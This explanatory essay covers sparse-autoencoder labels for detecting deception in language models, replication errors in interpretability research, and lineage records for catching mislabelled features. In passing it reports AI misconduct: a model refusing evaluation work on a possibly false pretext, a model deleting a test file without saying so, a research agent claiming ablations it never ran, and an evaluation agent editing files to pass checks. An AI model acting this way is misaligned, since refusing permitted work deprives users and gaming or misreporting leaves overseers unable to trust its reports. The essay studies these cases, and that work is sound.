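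They tested steering on a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, with a version of the game about snails and slugs. They adjusted more than 100 hand-picked features on a scale from −1 (full suppression) to +1 (the maximum). Suppressing individual features with deception labels did not stop the lying. The feature labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods" made no difference at either end of the scale. The steering method itself worked, since it could stop the model from mentioning bananas.

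There were three exceptions:

- Suppressing three features at once sometimes prevented the lie, but it also made the output much less coherent.
- Maximising "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty confessions that read like public apologies.
- Maximising "People falling for deception or trickery" could make the model lie in response to prompts that otherwise got honest answers.

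The confessions came from a feature that no search for "deception" would return.

The failed suppression is weaker evidence than it appears, because suppressing an inactive feature changes nothing. DeLeeuw and colleagues conclude that deception features seldom fired during the lies in either Llama or Gemma. They give no measurements for Llama, but if they are right, many of the features they turned down had little or no activity to suppress.

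### Did unlabelled features do better?

DeLeeuw and colleagues contrast these failures with a second experiment that ignored the labels. They gave a Llama 70B model 149 prompts about insider trading and sorted the responses into those that made the trade, those that found a trade without making it, and refusals. For each SAE feature, they then computed

|average activation when the model traded − average activation when it refused|

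and kept the features with the largest differences. In their plots, trades and refusals form visibly separate groups, both for an SAE on an 8B model and for one on a 70B model.

This does not show that unlabelled features detect lies better than labelled ones. Making an illegal trade differs from lying about one's role in a game, and DeLeeuw and colleagues did not try the unlabelled method on the game. The best features in the 8B model also had labels, including "Financial trading transactions" and "Trade execution code patterns". These features may have separated responses that contain a trade from those that don't, which a simple text search could do.

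The experiment also needed a test on new prompts. Each SAE had about 65,000 features, so even if none were related to the choice, around 3,250 would pass a 5% significance test by chance. A plot made from the same 149 examples can't show how many of the differences would recur on new prompts.

DeLeeuw and colleagues call their findings preliminary. They had no budget for computing, lost some records when a website closed, and ran too few trials to draw statistical conclusions about most models. They also point out that the features behind lying may be so involved in playing the game that switching them off makes the output incoherent. In that case, some of the incoherent responses came from steering the right features.

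### Why a deception feature might stay silent

The deception features may have stayed inactive because their labels were wrong, or because the labels correctly described features that respond to talk about deception rather than to lying. Labelling models receive excerpts of ordinary text, where the word "deception" usually appears because someone is writing about it. A player who lies by saying "I am a Liberal" doesn't mention deception, so a feature for talk about deception should not activate on that sentence. A label based on news stories about fraud could still score well on the usual tests.

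The game makes this explanation less certain, because its rules discuss lying at length. A feature for talk about deception should fire on the rules even if it does not fire on the lie itself. DeLeeuw and colleagues do not say clearly whether they measured activity on the whole prompt or only on the model's speech. The rules also mention secret roles, which could be why the secrecy feature fired.

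The SAE may also have no feature for this kind of lie, because it is too small or because the model represents lying through many directions at once. Or the model may represent a bluff in a game as ordinary play, in which case a feature for real deception should not activate.

A small experiment could separate some of these explanations. The speaker's assigned role determines whether "I am a Liberal" is a lie, so the words can stay the same:

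| What the model processes | A feature that tracks lying | A feature for talk about deception |
|---|---|---|
| A Liberal says "I am a Liberal" | Silent | Silent |
| The Fascist Leader says "I am a Liberal" | Fires | Silent |
| A Liberal truthfully says "Someone here is deceiving us" | Silent | Fires |

A feature that does not activate in any of the three rows is probably mislabeled. If no feature in the dictionary responds differently to the first two rows, either the SAE does not capture the difference or the model does not represent it at that layer. The researcher could repeat the test with lies told outside a game to see whether bluffing is a special case.

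### Choosing features before naming them

In the work that has done best with SAE features, researchers looked for features connected to a behaviour and wrote the labels afterwards. At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, studied why a model trained on a narrow set of bad answers, such as wrong advice about car repairs, starts giving malicious answers on other subjects. They compared GPT-4o before and after such training:

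1. They ranked 2.1 million SAE features by how much their average activation had increased on 44 test prompts, and kept 1,000.
2. They steered the model with each one and kept the ten that most strongly controlled the malicious behaviour.
3. Only then did they label the ten, using their strongest examples and descriptions written by the OpenAI model o3.

The strongest feature, labelled "toxic persona", fires on speech by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it reduced misbehaviour in the retrained models. The change in its activation separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. Its activation also increased when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the behavioural test still gave a misalignment score of 0%. The test first detected misalignment at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code.

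A keyword search would have missed much of this list. The other nine labels include "understatement", "scathing review" and "first person narrative", and none of the ten mentions deception or misalignment.

Wang and colleagues validated the toxic persona feature as a cause of one known behaviour and as a warning sign for a whole model. They did not test whether it distinguishes a lie from an honest answer in a single conversation. They note that theirs was a fairly easy case, because they knew what they were looking for, could grade it automatically, and had two closely related models to compare.

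Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, removed the need for a second model. They took good and bad answers by one model to the same prompt and estimated how much each feature had contributed to each answer. For feature i at token t, the estimate is

δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

where d is the feature's direction, a is the model's activation, ā is the average activation, and g is the slope of the loss, a number that is higher when the answer is less probable. Suppose the slope along d is −0.2 and the activation lies 3 units above average in that direction. Then δ is 0.6, so replacing this part of the activation with its average would raise the loss by about 0.6. If the figure for the good answer is 0.1, the feature favours the bad answer by 0.5.

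They averaged this difference over 35 pairs of answers from a misaligned model and 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. For each model, they steered with the 100 highest-ranked features. More of these features changed the behaviour than when they steered with the 100 features chosen by difference in activation.

The same feature came first in both cases, but its name depended on the evidence used to label it. GPT-5 described it as "long-form political argumentation" based on the texts that activate it most, and as "provocative, aggressive, and incendiary" writing based on the answers the model gave when steered with it. Dupre la Tour and Mossing called it the "provocative" feature. A dictionary built in the usual way would list it under politics, where hardly anyone looking for safety problems would search.

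Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, used labels as a second filter. They studied reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. People had marked one answer in each pair as preferred, and the researchers gave each of 16,384 features a score:

s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

Here h⁺ and h⁻ are the feature's total activation on preferred and rejected answers, and C is a constant that keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. With totals of 30 and 10 and a C of 10, s is 20/50, or 0.4. GPT-4o then rated how relevant the highest-ranked features were to safety, which left 32 features with the top rating. In a separate check on 500 random features, GPT-4o and human raters gave the same rating more than 80% of the time.

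To validate the 32 features, Shi and colleagues used them to choose which training pairs to alter. Reversing the preference in 5% of the pairs lowered the smaller model's safety score from 92.3 to 71.8 and left its score for ordinary conversation roughly unchanged. Reversing a random 5% had almost no effect on safety. Removing the 4% of pairs that scored worst raised the safety score to 94.2. The features, as a group, therefore identify useful training data, but these experiments do not test each label or show that any feature detects deception.

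GPT-4o described their top feature, number 1472, as content that engages in or promotes harmful or discriminatory material. But the feature's score is +0.59, so it is more active on the preferred answers, which are usually the safer ones. Perhaps it fires on refusals that discuss the harm being avoided. A dashboard that showed only the label would raise alarms about good answers.

Choosing features by difference has its own risks. The forum post *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession* labels one such feature "Appreciative Deflection" because its strongest examples often praise a question and then avoid it. The post calls its labels "qualitative shorthand" and the differences correlations, because its author had not steered the model. The effect disappeared when the analysis included the whole conversation.

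### What to show beside a label

A safety dashboard should let its readers see what a label has been tested for. An invented entry might look like this:

| Shown on the dashboard | Entry |
|---|---|
| Label and source | "Deception", written by a language model from 40 excerpts |
| Feature | Full model name, hook point, SAE file and index |
| How it was chosen | Keyword search |
| Passages about fraud | Fires on 34 of 40 |
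| Lies by this model | Fires on 3 of 40 |
| Honest answers to the same questions | Fires on 2 of 40 |
| Effect of steering | No change in how often the model lies |
| Ordinary transcripts | Fires in 1.2% |

A reader who saw only the first row would think this feature detects lies. The test results show that it responds to the topic of fraud and is nearly useless for detecting lies. The label should also have a date or version number, because a later labelling model may replace it.

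### What a silent feature does not prove

Developers sometimes draw conclusions from features that did not fire. Claude Opus 4.6 refused to help disguise safety tests as ordinary use, and claimed that the work would undermine safety evaluations, although its purpose was to improve them. Anthropic wondered whether this was a false excuse. Anthropic found no new activity in features for concealment, deception or false excuses while the model explained itself, and took this as evidence against the suspicion.

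In the later case of Mythos Preview, Anthropic interpreted a similar lack of feature activation differently. The model had deleted a test file without mentioning it. Written descriptions of its activations referred to a grader on about 10% of tokens, but no SAE feature for awareness of a grader fired. Anthropic trusted the descriptions and suggested that its SAE might be too small to have learned such a feature.

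Either reading can be reasonable, depending on how often the feature fires when the behaviour is present. Suppose one answer in ten is a lie, and a feature fires on 40% of lies and 2% of honest answers. If it is silent, the probability of a lie is

(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.98) ≈ 6.4%

So when the feature doesn't fire, the probability of a lie falls only from 10% to 6.4%. If the feature fired on 95% of lies, the probability would fall to about 0.6%. If it fired on 2% of lies, the same rate as for honest answers, the probability would stay at 10%.

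A developer who wants to cite a feature's inactivity as evidence that a model isn't lying has to measure how often the feature fires on known lies, preferably ones told by the same model in similar situations. Testing it on passages about lying isn't enough, because a feature can fire on all of them and still miss every lie the model tells.

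## Re-running an interpretability study to find errors

Other researchers may still find a wrong name in a published result by repeating the study. They are likely to find it only if they repeat the step that introduced the error, and many repeat studies start from the original files, so they may skip that step.

### Three ways to repeat a study

Researchers disagree about what to call these checks. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), who had AI agents reproduce social science results, use "reproducibility" for the same data and "replicability" for new data. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, call an exact repeat a "replication" and a repeat under varied conditions a "reproduction". Plainer names avoid the confusion:

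- **Re-running** means running the original program on the original files.
- **Rewriting** means writing a new program from the paper's description and running it on the original files.
- **Rebuilding** means getting the data and labels again from their sources before analysing them.

Suppose a study finds that feature 812, labelled "deception", is three times as active when a model gives wrong answers. But the script that saved the labels dropped the first line of the file, so every feature has its neighbour's label, and feature 812 is about card games.

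| Check | Where the label comes from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Re-running | The study's label file | "Deception" is three times as active |
| Rewriting | The study's label file | "Deception" is three times as active |
| Rebuilding | The publisher's label file | "Card games" is three times as active |

The new program may repeat the old one's error even if they share no code, because both load the same file. Rebuilding that file won't reveal the error if the source already contains it. If the publisher's own label for a feature were wrong, the reviewer would have to test the feature on new text. In the heart disease data, a fresh download from UCI would have contained the same reversed chest-pain labels.

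Close agreement between repeat studies is weak evidence that the names are right. In *The reliability of replications* (2025), 85 teams tried to reproduce the numbers in a study of immigration and policy preferences. Teams with the original program got the same sign and the same side of the significance cutoff for 95.7% of results, compared with 89.3% for teams with only a description. Results matched to two decimal places 76.9% and 48.1% of the time, respectively. A reversed label in the data would not have changed any of these percentages. The gap between the groups also shows that small mismatches are normal when teams rewrite the program, so a mismatch alone doesn't indicate a naming error.

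### Errors that a second program found

Rewriting a program to find errors works better when the original program itself misplaced the names. In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) studied whether the activations of models that process images and text together reflect dangers that depend on both, such as a question about serving a dish when the photograph shows spoiled food. Two of their programs extracted activations for the same samples, and the values differed by as much as 370.

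One program had handled the samples in batches and put the activations in a single long list, with the first batch at every layer followed by the second batch at every layer. At the end, it divided the list as if all the samples for layer 1 came first. With four samples, two layers and batches of two, the result would be:

| Name on the saved row | What the row contains |
|---|---|
| Layer 1, sample 1 | Layer 1, sample 1 |
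| Layer 1, sample 2 | Layer 1, sample 2 |
| Layer 1, sample 3 | **Layer 2, sample 1** |
| Layer 1, sample 4 | **Layer 2, sample 2** |
| Layer 2, sample 1 | **Layer 1, sample 3** |
| Layer 2, sample 2 | **Layer 1, sample 4** |
| Layer 2, sample 3 | Layer 2, sample 3 |
| Layer 2, sample 4 | Layer 2, sample 4 |

With more batches and layers, nearly every row is wrong. The cosine similarity between the two sets of activations was still above 0.99, so comparing only their directions would not have revealed the error. Zhang and colleagues first ruled out other causes, for example by extracting 64 samples alone and in three different groupings, which gave identical values each time. They found the fault by searching the saved file for one activation they already knew. They then withdrew a claim that their measurement was reproducible across runs and recomputed the numbers.

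A second mismatch was more serious. Zhang and colleagues were comparing a separate safety check with a classifier that takes little compute and was trained on the model's activations. Each comparison used one harmless and one harmful sample. The list that assigned samples to training or testing had two entries per comparison, but several scripts matched it to a list with one. The software dropped the surplus entries without a warning, and every comparison after the first got its assignment from the wrong entry. They discovered the fault when an independent second implementation gave different results. Correcting it changed the numbers only modestly but reversed the study's central conclusion about which method did better. They found both errors before submitting the paper.

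### Token positions, metrics and old files

A measurement can also depend on a choice that its name leaves out. To find out how much a feature matters, researchers often switch it off and measure how much the model's next-token predictions change. Most features are active at many tokens, and researchers usually measure at the token where the feature is strongest. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, points out that this token depends on the SAE, so a comparison of two SAEs often measures the same feature at different tokens.

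Noël trained six SAEs from the same random start with different settings, so that a given number meant the same feature in each. Two SAEs chose the same strongest token for only 13.9% of features in Gemma 2 2B and 11.3% in Gemma 3 1B. The table shows how much of the variation in measured effects came from the SAEs disagreeing about individual features:

| Model | Each SAE measured at its own strongest token | All SAEs measured at the same token |
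|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 7.6% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 11.9% | 2.4% |

Most of the apparent disagreement came from the token position. An earlier version of the paper concluded that causal importance is not a property of a feature, and Noël withdrew that conclusion. The correction covers only features that were active at a common token in all six SAEs, and another reasonable way of choosing that token gave 6.3% for Gemma 3 instead of 2.4%.

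The name of a metric can hide a choice in the same way. Noël compared the rarest features of a trained SAE with similarly rare features of a random one. The trained SAE's features had 0.68 times the effect of the random SAE's by the raw measure, but 1.69 times after dividing by the size of the change to the activations. A researcher could call either number the "causal effect", and the choice would determine which SAE's features appeared to have the larger effect.

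Noël's third problem was an old file. Noël corrected how the program sampled features and saved new results, but the analysis kept reading the old ones. It therefore compared a small text collection with a larger one using two feature samples that shared only 7 of 240 features, and the difference between the samples looked like an effect of the amount of text. Re-running the analysis on the same files would have given the same wrong answer. Noël regenerated the numbers, and the program no longer compares files that share less than 80% of their features.

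*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) corrects a June 2026 paper by Reblitz-Richardson, which had reported a 7- to 15-fold difference in fragility between late and early layers. The raw measure inflated this ratio because it did not account for differences in activation scale between layers. The layers were named correctly, so this was an error of units.

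The effect of the other case is unknown. In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026), researchers copied activations from one run of a model into another, which works only if the saved layer and the receiving layer match. They confirmed the match for the Llama and Mistral models but not for StableLM-2. They released a corrected program but had not yet re-run StableLM-2 with it. No layer stood out in the original results, but copying from the wrong layer could also have caused that.

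### What the small number of cases shows

It is hard to find replications from 2025 and 2026 in which outsiders traced a changed result to a wrong layer, token position, metric or dataset version. Most of the cases above come from researchers who checked their own work, as OpenAI did when it corrected the GELU function behind its neuron explanations. Ronge and colleagues did find wrong labels when they repeated Anthropic's work using Llama 3.1, but by testing features on new words.

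We can infer little about how common these errors are from a handful of cases. Suppose 50 of 1,000 studies contain one, outsiders carefully repeat 20 of the 1,000, and they notice half of the errors they encounter. On average, they would repeat one faulty study and have an even chance of noticing its error. An error rate of 5% could therefore easily produce no published cases. A rate of 0.5% could too, so a lack of published cases wouldn't be evidence that the errors are common either.

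People also tend to find the kind of error they are looking for. A 2026 audit of the heart disease data looked for other problems and missed the reversed chest-pain labels.

Automated searches cover more studies, but the discrepancies they count are not naming errors. *ReproBridge* (2026) reports 238 contradictions between machine learning papers and their code, such as a learning rate of 0.0001 in the paper and 0.001 in the code. No person has validated these contradictions.

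### AI agents that run the program

In February 2026, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, presented MechEvalAgent, a system that uses Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to evaluate interpretability research. They tested it on 30 projects. In ten, an AI agent had tried to replicate a known finding. In another ten, an agent had explored an open question, such as how a model represents sarcasm. People had written the other ten. MechEvalAgent checked each project for three things:

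- **Coherence:** whether the conclusions match the results, the program follows the plan, and the report justifies its choices and gives measures of uncertainty.
- **Reproducibility:** whether the program runs and computes what it should, and whether a new session that can't see the report gets results within 5% of the original.
- **Generalizability:** whether the finding holds for at least one new example and one new model, and whether any new method works on a similar task.

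Over 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one coherence check. These figures make the projects look worse than they were, partly because Bai and colleagues ran every evaluation three times and counted a check as failed if any run failed it. Many of the failures were missing packages or arrays of the wrong shape, which the research agents often fixed a few steps later. The most common coherence failure, in 80% of projects, was a lack of error bars or other measures of uncertainty.

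Three of the researchers also evaluated the projects, one person per project. MechEvalAgent agreed with them on 86.4% of checks for the replications and 80.5% for each of the other two groups. Agreement fell to about 45% for versions that could not run the program.

The human reviewers found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and 51 others. Bai and colleagues give the share of issues that only MechEvalAgent found as 22.6% for coherence, 55.3% for reproducibility and 57.1% for generalizability. These add up to more than 100%, so each must be a share of a different total, presumably all the issues that anyone found in that category. The percentages are hard to check because the paper does not give those totals, and its appendix lists per-project averages that would amount to about 137 issues found only by MechEvalAgent, not 51.

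In two projects, the report misdescribed how a metric was computed. In one, the research agent reported testing its explanation with a "logit correlation", but the program used only the first 20 examples. The correlation was 0.66 on those examples and 0.72 on the full dataset. MechEvalAgent caught this error, but the human reviewer did not. In the other project, the report gave a neuron's average support across several tasks as +0.13, but the number came from the translation task alone. Only the human reviewer caught this error.

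In both cases the report named the metric actually used but misdescribed the data behind it. The group's 2025 post *MechEvalAgent* describes a case closer to a full substitution. A research agent claimed to have run ablations, which test a component by switching it off, but its program showed that it had not. It also claimed causal validation after using non-causal checks.

MechEvalAgent could catch some naming errors, because its checklist covers indexing, metric formulas and dataset handling. It might well have found the misfiled activations. It would probably miss a wrong label file, since the new session starts from the project's own files. The test on a new example could expose a false label, but one success is enough to pass. Agents also need supervision, because in early runs MechEvalAgent sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass.

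### Auditing assumptions and sharing corrections

An audit from May 2026 looked for a different fault. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability papers make causal claims without stating the assumptions those claims need. If switching off a component changes a model's answer, for example, the conclusion that this component produces the answer assumes that no other pathway was involved. They coded ten papers on four questions:

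| Question | Results for the ten papers |
|---|---|
| A. Does the abstract make a causal claim and state its basis? | Explicit claim with a basis: 0. Explicit claim without one: 2. Implied claim: 8 |
| B. Does the main text state the assumptions? | In their own section: 0. In part: 6. Not at all: 4 |
| C. Is there a test that could prove the claim wrong? | Yes: 0. In part: 3. No: 7 |
| D. Does the paper treat a good validation score as proof of the cause? | Yes: 5. In part: 3. No: 2 |

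Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and one person coded them, so the counts do not estimate how common the problem is. In a follow-up, two people coded 30 papers and again found no section devoted to assumptions, but they read only abstracts and basic details such as the venue, so they could not have seen one. They also agreed poorly on question B (Cohen's kappa = 0.26).

This kind of audit is unlikely to find a naming error. A paper could state every assumption about cause and effect and still have its labels shifted by one row. The audit would help if authors listed "each label describes its feature" as an assumption and then tested it. Lin and Liu list a similar assumption behind SAE research, that each feature stands for a single concept.

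In June 2026, Lan and colleagues proposed a public platform where researchers could post repeat studies, negative results and small corrections that don't merit a paper. The community would turn the lessons into guidelines. The platform would also record which claims depend on which evidence, and warn people who follow a claim when something it depends on fails. It would not find naming errors by itself, but a reviewer who found one could report it there. The platform is still only a proposal and has no users.

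One illustrative audit examines an invented study of a model that labels patients' descriptions as urgent or not. The auditors reproduce the main plots and get similar effects, but then notice that the study measured only the probability of "urgent". If restoring one component's activation raises the probabilities of both "urgent" and "not urgent" from 20% to 40%, because other words become less likely, the study's metric doubles but the model is no closer to choosing "urgent" over "not urgent". Re-running the study without checking the metric would have reproduced the misleading number.

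### What to check when time is short

Bai and colleagues' human reviewers needed an average of 2.2 hours per project, and 3.35 hours for the projects that people had written. A reviewer can easily spend that long getting old software to run, which says little about whether the names are right. With only an afternoon, it makes sense to check the names first:

1. **Choose one claim.** List every name it depends on: the model, layer, token position, feature, label file, dataset version and metric.
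2. **Find those names in the program.** Read the metric's formula and see how many examples it uses. This would have exposed the correlation that used only 20 examples, without running anything.
3. **Follow one item from start to finish.** Extract a single activation again and compare it with the saved row, number by number. Pick one from the middle of the file, because the first and last rows can be right when most others are wrong.
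4. **Test one name against outside evidence.** For a variable, use the original study or form. For a feature, use new text, including near misses.
5. **Change one choice.** Try another token position or another version of the metric. If the conclusion reverses, the report has to state and defend the choice.
6. **Re-run the main result.** Check that the program reads the latest files, not ones from before a correction.
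7. **Rewrite one step.** The best candidate is the step that joins the names to the numbers.

A reviewer who runs out of time should list the names still unchecked, so that readers do not mistake a successful re-run for a check of those names.

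## Recording lineage and what it can catch

Anyone who repeats a finished study has to work out which files went into it. If the software records this while the study runs, a reviewer can look it up. Unlike re-running one study, these lineage records can also show which other results used the same file.

### Entities, activities and agents

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, has a standard vocabulary for such records. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) has three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file. An activity takes place over a period of time and uses or produces entities, as a training run does. An agent is a person, organisation or program with some responsibility for what happened. Relations connect the three:

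| Relation | Example from the lender |
|---|---|
| used | The training run read the loan table |
| wasGeneratedBy | The training run produced the credit model |
| wasDerivedFrom | The credit model came from the loan table |
| wasAssociatedWith | An analyst was responsible for the training run |

A process can use something without the result deriving from it. W3C gives the example of an artist who mixes some paint but never puts it on the canvas, so the activity used the paint but the painting does not derive from it. Software can easily record which files a run opened. Deciding which of them affected the result is harder, and the W3C standard does not prescribe a method.

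OpenLineage, an open standard for data pipelines, has a simpler scheme. Its *Object Model* describes a job as a defined piece of work, such as a nightly script, and a run as one occurrence of that job. Software usually sends one event when a run starts and another when it finishes, each with a time and the names of the datasets involved. In OpenLineage's example, an event from December 2020 records that the job "process_taxes" finished and wrote the table "unpaid_taxes". A service collects the events and connects two runs whenever one reads what the other wrote. Any other details go into attachments called facets.

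People can use these records to trace a result back to what it depended on. The documentation of prov, a Python library for PROV records, gives the example of asking which source files a report came from. People can also trace forward from an input, for example to find which dashboards and reports need redoing if a label file is wrong. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system that records what AI agents do, calls this a "blast-radius" query.

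Both questions can be answered by following links through a network. *Managing Data Lineage of O&G Machine Learning Models* (Thiago, Souza and colleagues, 2020) describes a single interface for both, built at IBM. The user gives a starting point, the type of item to look for and a direction. For example, to find the trained models that depend on production data from oil well 12153, the user starts at the well, searches forward and stops at trained models.

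### Versions and hashes

Answers drawn from a lineage record are only as reliable as the names in it. OpenLineage names a dataset by its location, such as a database and table, so a new file saved in the same place as an old one gets the same name. A facet can record the version, but only where the storage system keeps versions.

The PROV standard has two web addresses, one for the text of 30 April 2013 and one for the latest version. A record that cites the dated address will still refer to the same text in ten years. Gemma Scope's "canonical" names work like the latest-version address, because they lead to whatever file the publisher currently recommends.

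A file hash identifies a file by its contents instead of its location. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. Changing one letter in the file changes the hash completely, and two different files practically never share one. If Google had published hashes for its two layer-2 SAEs with average L0s of 141 and 142, identical hashes would have shown that the files were the same. Different hashes would not have proved that the SAEs differed, because the same parameters saved in another format have a different hash.

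Hashing each row finds repeated rows in a file. This would have exposed the repeated patients in Lapp's Kaggle copy of the heart disease data.

A hash can also commit researchers to a file they have not released. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026), an SAE study, fixed the version of every model and dataset in an internal protocol and published the first 16 characters of the protocol's hash. Outsiders can't re-run the study because its software is not public, but if the protocol is released later, they can use the hash to check that it hasn't changed.

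### An SAE replaced without its labels

Here is an invented pipeline from a model checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's weights) to a safety report. The four characters after each item are the start of its hash.

| Step | Inputs | Output | Other details |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Download the checkpoint | Publisher's file | Model 41d0 | Full name, base version |
| 2. Read activations | Model 41d0, text 5f08 | Activations 7b2e | Hook point "blocks.12.hook_resid_post" |
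| 3. Train the SAE | Activations 7b2e | SAE 9c41 | Seed 1, saved as "sae/layer12" |
| 4. Write the labels | Model 41d0, SAE 9c41, text 5f08 | Labels e630 | Labelling model, prompt, date |
| 5. Build the dashboard | Model 41d0, SAE 9c41, labels e630 | Dashboard c7a5 | Hook point |
| 6. Write the report | Dashboard c7a5 | Report 20bb | Author, date |

In W3C's notation, the main part of step 4 looks like this:

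```
entity(sae_9c41, [ex:path="sae/layer12"])
entity(labels_e630)
activity(labelling_1)
agent(labelling_model)
used(labelling_1, sae_9c41)
wasGeneratedBy(labels_e630, labelling_1)
wasDerivedFrom(labels_e630, sae_9c41)
wasAssociatedWith(labelling_1, labelling_model)
```

A month later, someone retrains the SAE and saves it over the old one. They rebuild the dashboard and write a new report, but they forget the labels:

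| Step | Inputs | Output | Other details |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7. Retrain the SAE | Activations 7b2e | SAE d81f | Seed 2, saved as "sae/layer12" |
| 8. Rebuild the dashboard | Model 41d0, SAE d81f, labels e630 | Dashboard f394 | Hook point |
| 9. Write a new report | Dashboard f394 | Report 8a17 | Author, date |

There is no error message, because both SAEs have 16,384 features. Nearly every label is now on the wrong feature, since a new seed changes the order of the features and, as Gerasimov and colleagues found, many of the features themselves. Reading the labels wouldn't reveal the mistake either, because they look as sensible as before.

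The record gives two routes from a dashboard back to an SAE. One is direct, and the other goes through the labels. Both should lead to the same file. If the records are in two database tables, this query lists the dashboards where they don't:

```
SELECT d.dashboard, d.sae AS shown, l.sae AS described
FROM dashboards AS d
LEFT JOIN labels AS l ON d.labels = l.file
WHERE l.sae IS NULL OR d.sae <> l.sae
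```

The result is one row:

| Dashboard | SAE shown | SAE that the labels describe |
|---|---|---|
| f394 | d81f | 9c41 |

The condition `l.sae IS NULL` adds any dashboard whose labels have no recorded SAE. Without it, that dashboard would be missing from the list and would seem to have passed.

The query would also have found nothing if the records had contained paths instead of hashes, because both SAEs have the path "sae/layer12". In OpenLineage, the hash could go into a custom facet on the dataset, but a new facet replaces any earlier one with the same name on the same dataset. After step 7, "sae/layer12" would therefore have the hash d81f, and a query that looked up the labels' SAE by name would get this new hash and report a match. Putting the hash in a facet on each run's inputs avoids this.

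Tracing forward from the label file e630 finds both dashboards and both reports. Only the later dashboard and report are wrong, so each result still has to be checked. The list of results can also be much too long, because lineage recorded for whole files leads from one false label to every report that used any label in the file. A newer OpenLineage facet can link individual fields, so users no longer have to assume that every input affected every output. For a run with three inputs and four outputs, that assumption would create 12 links, some of them false.

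Stopping the wrong dashboard from loading is better still. The labelling program can write the SAE's hash into the label file, and the dashboard program can reject labels whose hash doesn't match its SAE. This takes a few lines of code and works even if nobody ever runs a query.

### What existing systems record

Tribuo (Pocock, 2021), a machine learning library from Oracle, stores provenance inside the model. This record includes the location and SHA-256 hash of the training data, any transformations, the way columns map to the model's variables, and the training settings and random seeds.

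Tribuo also compares the names of incoming variables with those from training. It ignores unfamiliar names and stops only if none match. It would ignore a renamed column and keep running, and it would not detect swapped headings. The stored ranges can be more useful here because they allow a warning when, for example, yearly incomes replace monthly ones. Pocock says, without giving a measurement, that the design adds no overhead.

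Padovani, Anantharaj and Fiore (2025) present *yProv4ML*, a Python library that writes records in W3C's format. The researcher adds a line to the program for each dataset, setting or file to log, and the library adds details of the computing environment. They have used it on more than 500 graphics processors at once.

*Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems* (2025) explains that yProv4ML treats a logged item as an output unless the user marks it as an input. That default could easily hide a naming error. A label file logged without the mark would look like something the dashboard program had produced, so a backward search would not continue through it to the old SAE. The same paper reports that moving the bulky measurements to another format shrank a record from 39.82 to 2.74 megabytes, but neither yProv4ML paper gives a figure for how much the library slows training.

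Vonderhaar, Couder and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance*, used yProv4ML to make interpretability something an engineer can check. They replaced the vague requirement that a model be interpretable with specific ones, such as saving the training data, the preprocessing steps and the fitted function. They tried this on two models:

- For a linear regression, they followed the saved steps in Excel and got the same line.
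- For a classifier, they saved counterfactual explanations, which are changes to a person's data that would change the prediction. They could not reproduce the model's workings this way, but they could map which inputs led to which prediction.

Both are proofs of concept, with no users and no measurement of overhead. The library had no proper place for preprocessing steps, so Vonderhaar and colleagues had to save them as model parameters, a workaround they call incorrect. Their requirements also don't cover whether the names are correct. The heart disease data could meet every requirement with the chest-pain labels reversed, since Excel would reproduce the same coefficients under the same wrong headings.

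Kalo and colleagues (2025), in *Co-constructing Explanations for AI Systems using Provenance*, designed a chatbot that answers users' questions about how a system learned a category, such as Oscar-winning actors, from examples. The chatbot adds provenance records to a language model's prompt. Language models played six types of user, such as a business strategist and a data skeptic, in conversations of three turns each. Another language model scored the conversations from 1 to 5. Depending on the type of user, average scores were between 4.2 and 5.0 for correctness and between 3.0 and 4.0 for depth.

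Kalo and colleagues used simulated users instead of people, and they acknowledge doubts about whether simulated users can stand in for real ones. They interpret the correctness score as faithfulness to the record, so a chatbot that repeated a wrong name from the record could still score well.

In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), eight people evaluated a system that finds the passages behind a language model's answer. They judged that the passages contained the right amount of information 82% of the time. They thought less of passages from an ordinary retrieval system, which one participant said looked "more like a search result than provenance". Long passages were hard to interpret even when they contained nothing unnecessary. None of these evaluations tested whether the record helped anyone find a deliberately planted wrong name.

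How much recording slows a computation depends mostly on the level of detail. *DLProv* (Pina et al., 2025) records the steps of a deep learning workflow, from data preparation to evaluation, and added at most 1.4% to running time in its tests. *ProvQML* (2026) captures much finer detail about how a model was computed, and in the worst case increased running time from 54 seconds to 272.80. *CompProv Produces Machine Readable Graphs Encoding Microscopic Algebraic Provenance for Reproducible Computation* (Abramyan, Ala'anzy and Saeed, 2026) records every arithmetic operation, with a reported overhead of 2.1 to 10.4 times.

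A record of files is enough to catch a replaced SAE. An SAE with 16,384 features takes up roughly 300 megabytes, and an ordinary computer can hash that in about a second.

### Would lineage have caught the earlier errors?

The table below assumes a complete and correct record of every file, step and program version. "Prevented" means software could have stopped the error by comparing entries. "Located" means the record would have led someone to the error, and "missed" means the record would have looked normal.

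| Error | With lineage | Another check that catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed chest-pain codes | Missed | Comparing the codes with the 1986 study |
| Old German credit labels in use after the correction | Located | Counting the codes |
| German credit code that mixes single men with married women | Missed | The bank's own description of its codes |
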